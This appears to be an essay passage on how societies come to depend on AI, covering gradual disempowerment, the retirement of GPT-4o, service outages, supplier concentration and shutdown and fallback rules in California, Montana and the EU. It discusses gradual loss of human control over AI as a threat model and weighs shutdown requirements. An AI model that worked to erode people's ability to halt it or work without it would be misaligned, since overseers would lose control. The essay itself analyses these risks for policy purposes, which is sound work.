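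Societies can come to depend on AI without anyone ever having to decide whether machines should be in control. A hospital buys a program that plans its shifts, a ministry lets a model draft its regulations, and a newspaper uses one for its routine reports. Each decision may be sensible, and a hospital that refuses will have higher costs than its neighbour without changing the general direction. Kulveit and colleagues write that people could lose their influence without "any single transformative advance in AI capabilities". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also treats gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent or defining event. It therefore suggests that much of the remedy lies in managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people's needs are met. Switching off one model would do little, since no single model causes the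 problem.

By this argument, some kinds of vulnerability also seem useful. When Swedish insurance staff went on strike in 1977, Sårbarhetskommittén counted their power to stop the computers as a weakness in society, but that power also gave the staff influence. An insurer that replaces its claims staff with an automated system is safer from strikes by the committee's standards, but the people it used to employ have lost their bargaining power. Keeping trained people as a fallback would protect some of that power as well as the work.

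Institutions might not neglect people as soon as they stop needing their labour. Pensioners do little paid work and don't fight in wars, yet many democracies treat them fairly well because they vote. Norway has remained a democracy while getting a large share of its revenue from oil and gas, though it was a democracy long before it found oil. The danger of neglect seems greater in countries where elections and courts were already weak.

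*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep progressing, when a war, a chip shortage or a public revolt might interrupt it. That is a fair objection to the forecast, but an interruption would be good news only if it came while institutions could still work without AI. A later one would be the sudden outage that people had reason to fear.

*Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges that Claude and ChatGPT helped with its writing and editing. This shows no sign of dependence, since the paper could presumably have been written without them.

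### AI as an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think AI will spread much more slowly than such scenarios suggest, and that people can stay in control of it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call normal despite the enormous effects of both.

In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates several stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Early adopters try the product, and eventually people and organisations adapt to it. Each stage takes time, and a model that does well in tests may still make a poor product.

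Dependence mostly comes with the last stage. For years, many factory owners who bought electric motors put one large motor where the steam engine had been, and they could have switched back. Later they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. After that, going back to steam would have meant rebuilding the factory. The American figures for late 2026 suggest that most businesses have not reached this point with AI, since three-quarters of them don't use it at all.

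Narayanan and Kapoor have a good answer to the fear that machines will take control, but their comparison with electricity, if anything, makes the fear of depending on machines more plausible. Electricity is a normal technology, and no rich country could do without it. Slow adoption gives governments time to ask for fallbacks, but experienced staff may retire in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor do recommend policies that make society more resilient whatever goes wrong, which is much what Sårbarhetskommittén wanted.

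Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI's effects can arrive gradually at first without being continuous with those of past technologies. It also argues that the United States must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. Armed forces that accept this argument may adopt AI quickly even where mistakes are dangerous.

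Competition among suppliers is another reason for optimism. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others sell models that can do many of the same jobs, and users can often give the same instructions to a different model because they write them in ordinary language. ERMA's programs, by contrast, would have needed extensive rewriting to run on a rival's computer. The Defense Department needed seven months to remove Claude, but mostly because of the connections and approvals around it. A customer with two suppliers is much safer if one of them fails, raises its prices or refuses to serve it.

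Easy replacement protects an institution against the loss of a single model, but it also makes the institution less likely to be able to manage without any model. A manager who knows that another model is always available has little reason to keep staff who can do the work without one.

### Losing one model or all of them

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the previous model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. GPT-5 did better on most tests, but many users protested that they had lost something they relied on for work or even companionship. Within about a day, OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when, by its own account, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day.

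The episode shows why a more capable replacement can still fail. Users decided what level of work was acceptable, and some judged a model partly by its manner. The episode also shows that a planned withdrawal can succeed after a sudden one has failed. The 0.1 per cent figure is weaker evidence that nobody needed GPT-4o, because OpenAI had made another model the default and limited the old one to paying users.

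Outages of whole AI services have been short. In June 2025, a fault disrupted ChatGPT for much of a day. On 10 September, Claude was unavailable for about half an hour, and programmers joked about having to write code like cavemen. People complained, went for walks or used another chatbot, but most of the institutions they worked for carried on. We would expect this, since most people had been using these tools for less than three years. We can infer little from it about how an insurer that has reorganised its claims department around AI would cope without it.

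Switching to another chatbot works only if that service has spare capacity. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all had trouble on the same morning. The technology site TechCrunch suggested that people leaving ChatGPT might have overloaded the other two, though the companies did not confirm this. The explanation is plausible because overload can spread between suppliers, as it did among Microsoft's email servers. If three equal suppliers each used 80 per cent of their capacity and one failed, the other two could take on only half of its work.

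The competing suppliers also depend on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which makes most of the advanced chips they use, whether Nvidia, Google or Amazon designed them. If its factories stopped, the chips already in data centres would keep working for years, so customers would face shortages and higher prices before they lost the service. This would be more like Sweden's problem with spare parts than a blackout. A long power failure or a fault in widely shared software could stop several suppliers much faster.

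For most institutions, giving up all AI models now would mean working as they did in 2022. They had computers then and staff who knew the work, and many of those people are still in their jobs. Reverting from AI in 2026 is therefore far easier than reverting from computers. This advantage will shrink each year, and AI may also reduce the expertise that institutions kept when they adopted earlier computers. Bank of America's ERMA system replaced bookkeepers, but the bank still had people who understood banking. An institution that also leaves expert judgement to a model may lose the people who would know how to replace the model.

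However, some of the work that AI does exists only because other people use AI. Suppose an employer used to get 100 applications for a job, and its recruiters could read them in a day. Applicants then start using AI to write them, so the employer gets 400 and buys a model to sort them. If only this employer switches off its model, its recruiters will need four days to read the applications. If everyone loses AI, the number of applications should eventually fall back to about 100, which the recruiters can read in a day. Losing every model at once could therefore be easier for this employer than giving up its own model alone. This would not help a hospital that used AI to read scans, because just as many patients would need them.

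### What shutdown laws ask for

A law can require that people be able to stop an AI system, that they be able to work without it afterwards, or both. Legislators have found shutdown easier to require. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down completely, taking into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It would not have required customers to keep a way to work without the models.

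Montana briefly considered requiring both a way to disable AI control and a plan for operating without the AI. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), as Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced it, was mainly meant to protect people's right to own and use computers, but it also covered critical infrastructure that AI controlled wholly or partly. It required whoever deployed the AI to be able to disable its control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". They also had to have a policy that included a fallback for continuing to operate without the AI, and to review and test that policy every year.

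The testing may have been the most valuable part of the bill, because a loss of skill can otherwise go unnoticed. The bill did not define a reasonable time or specify how much of its normal service a water company had to maintain. Even so, a company that took the bill seriously would have learned before an emergency how much service it could provide manually.

The legislature then removed these duties, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), and the governor signed the weaker version on 16 April 2025. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the deployer needs only a reasonable risk management policy, which it may write after it has started using the system. In writing the policy, the deployer must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards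 agency NIST. NIST's framework recommends being able to deactivate a system that misbehaves, but a company can consider this advice and reject it. The law also applies only to AI that makes, or substantially influences, "consequential" decisions.

The European Union has firmer rules about stopping AI systems. Article 14 of its AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them (European Commission, *Article 14*). Those people must be able to disregard or override the system's output, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or something similar, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

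A factory machine may be safe once it stops moving, but stopping a system that decides who receives benefits may be dangerous, because people will go unpaid unless somebody else can process their claims. Article 15 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) allows companies to make a system robust through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but it does not oblige every user to keep staff who could take over. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

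Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which is not specific to AI, has set a stricter requirement for banks and other financial firms. They must have exit strategies for outside computer services that support their critical functions, including plans to move the work to another supplier or bring it in-house without disrupting their business. A bank that rents an AI model for such work therefore needs a plan for leaving its supplier, but that plan can be to switch to another model.
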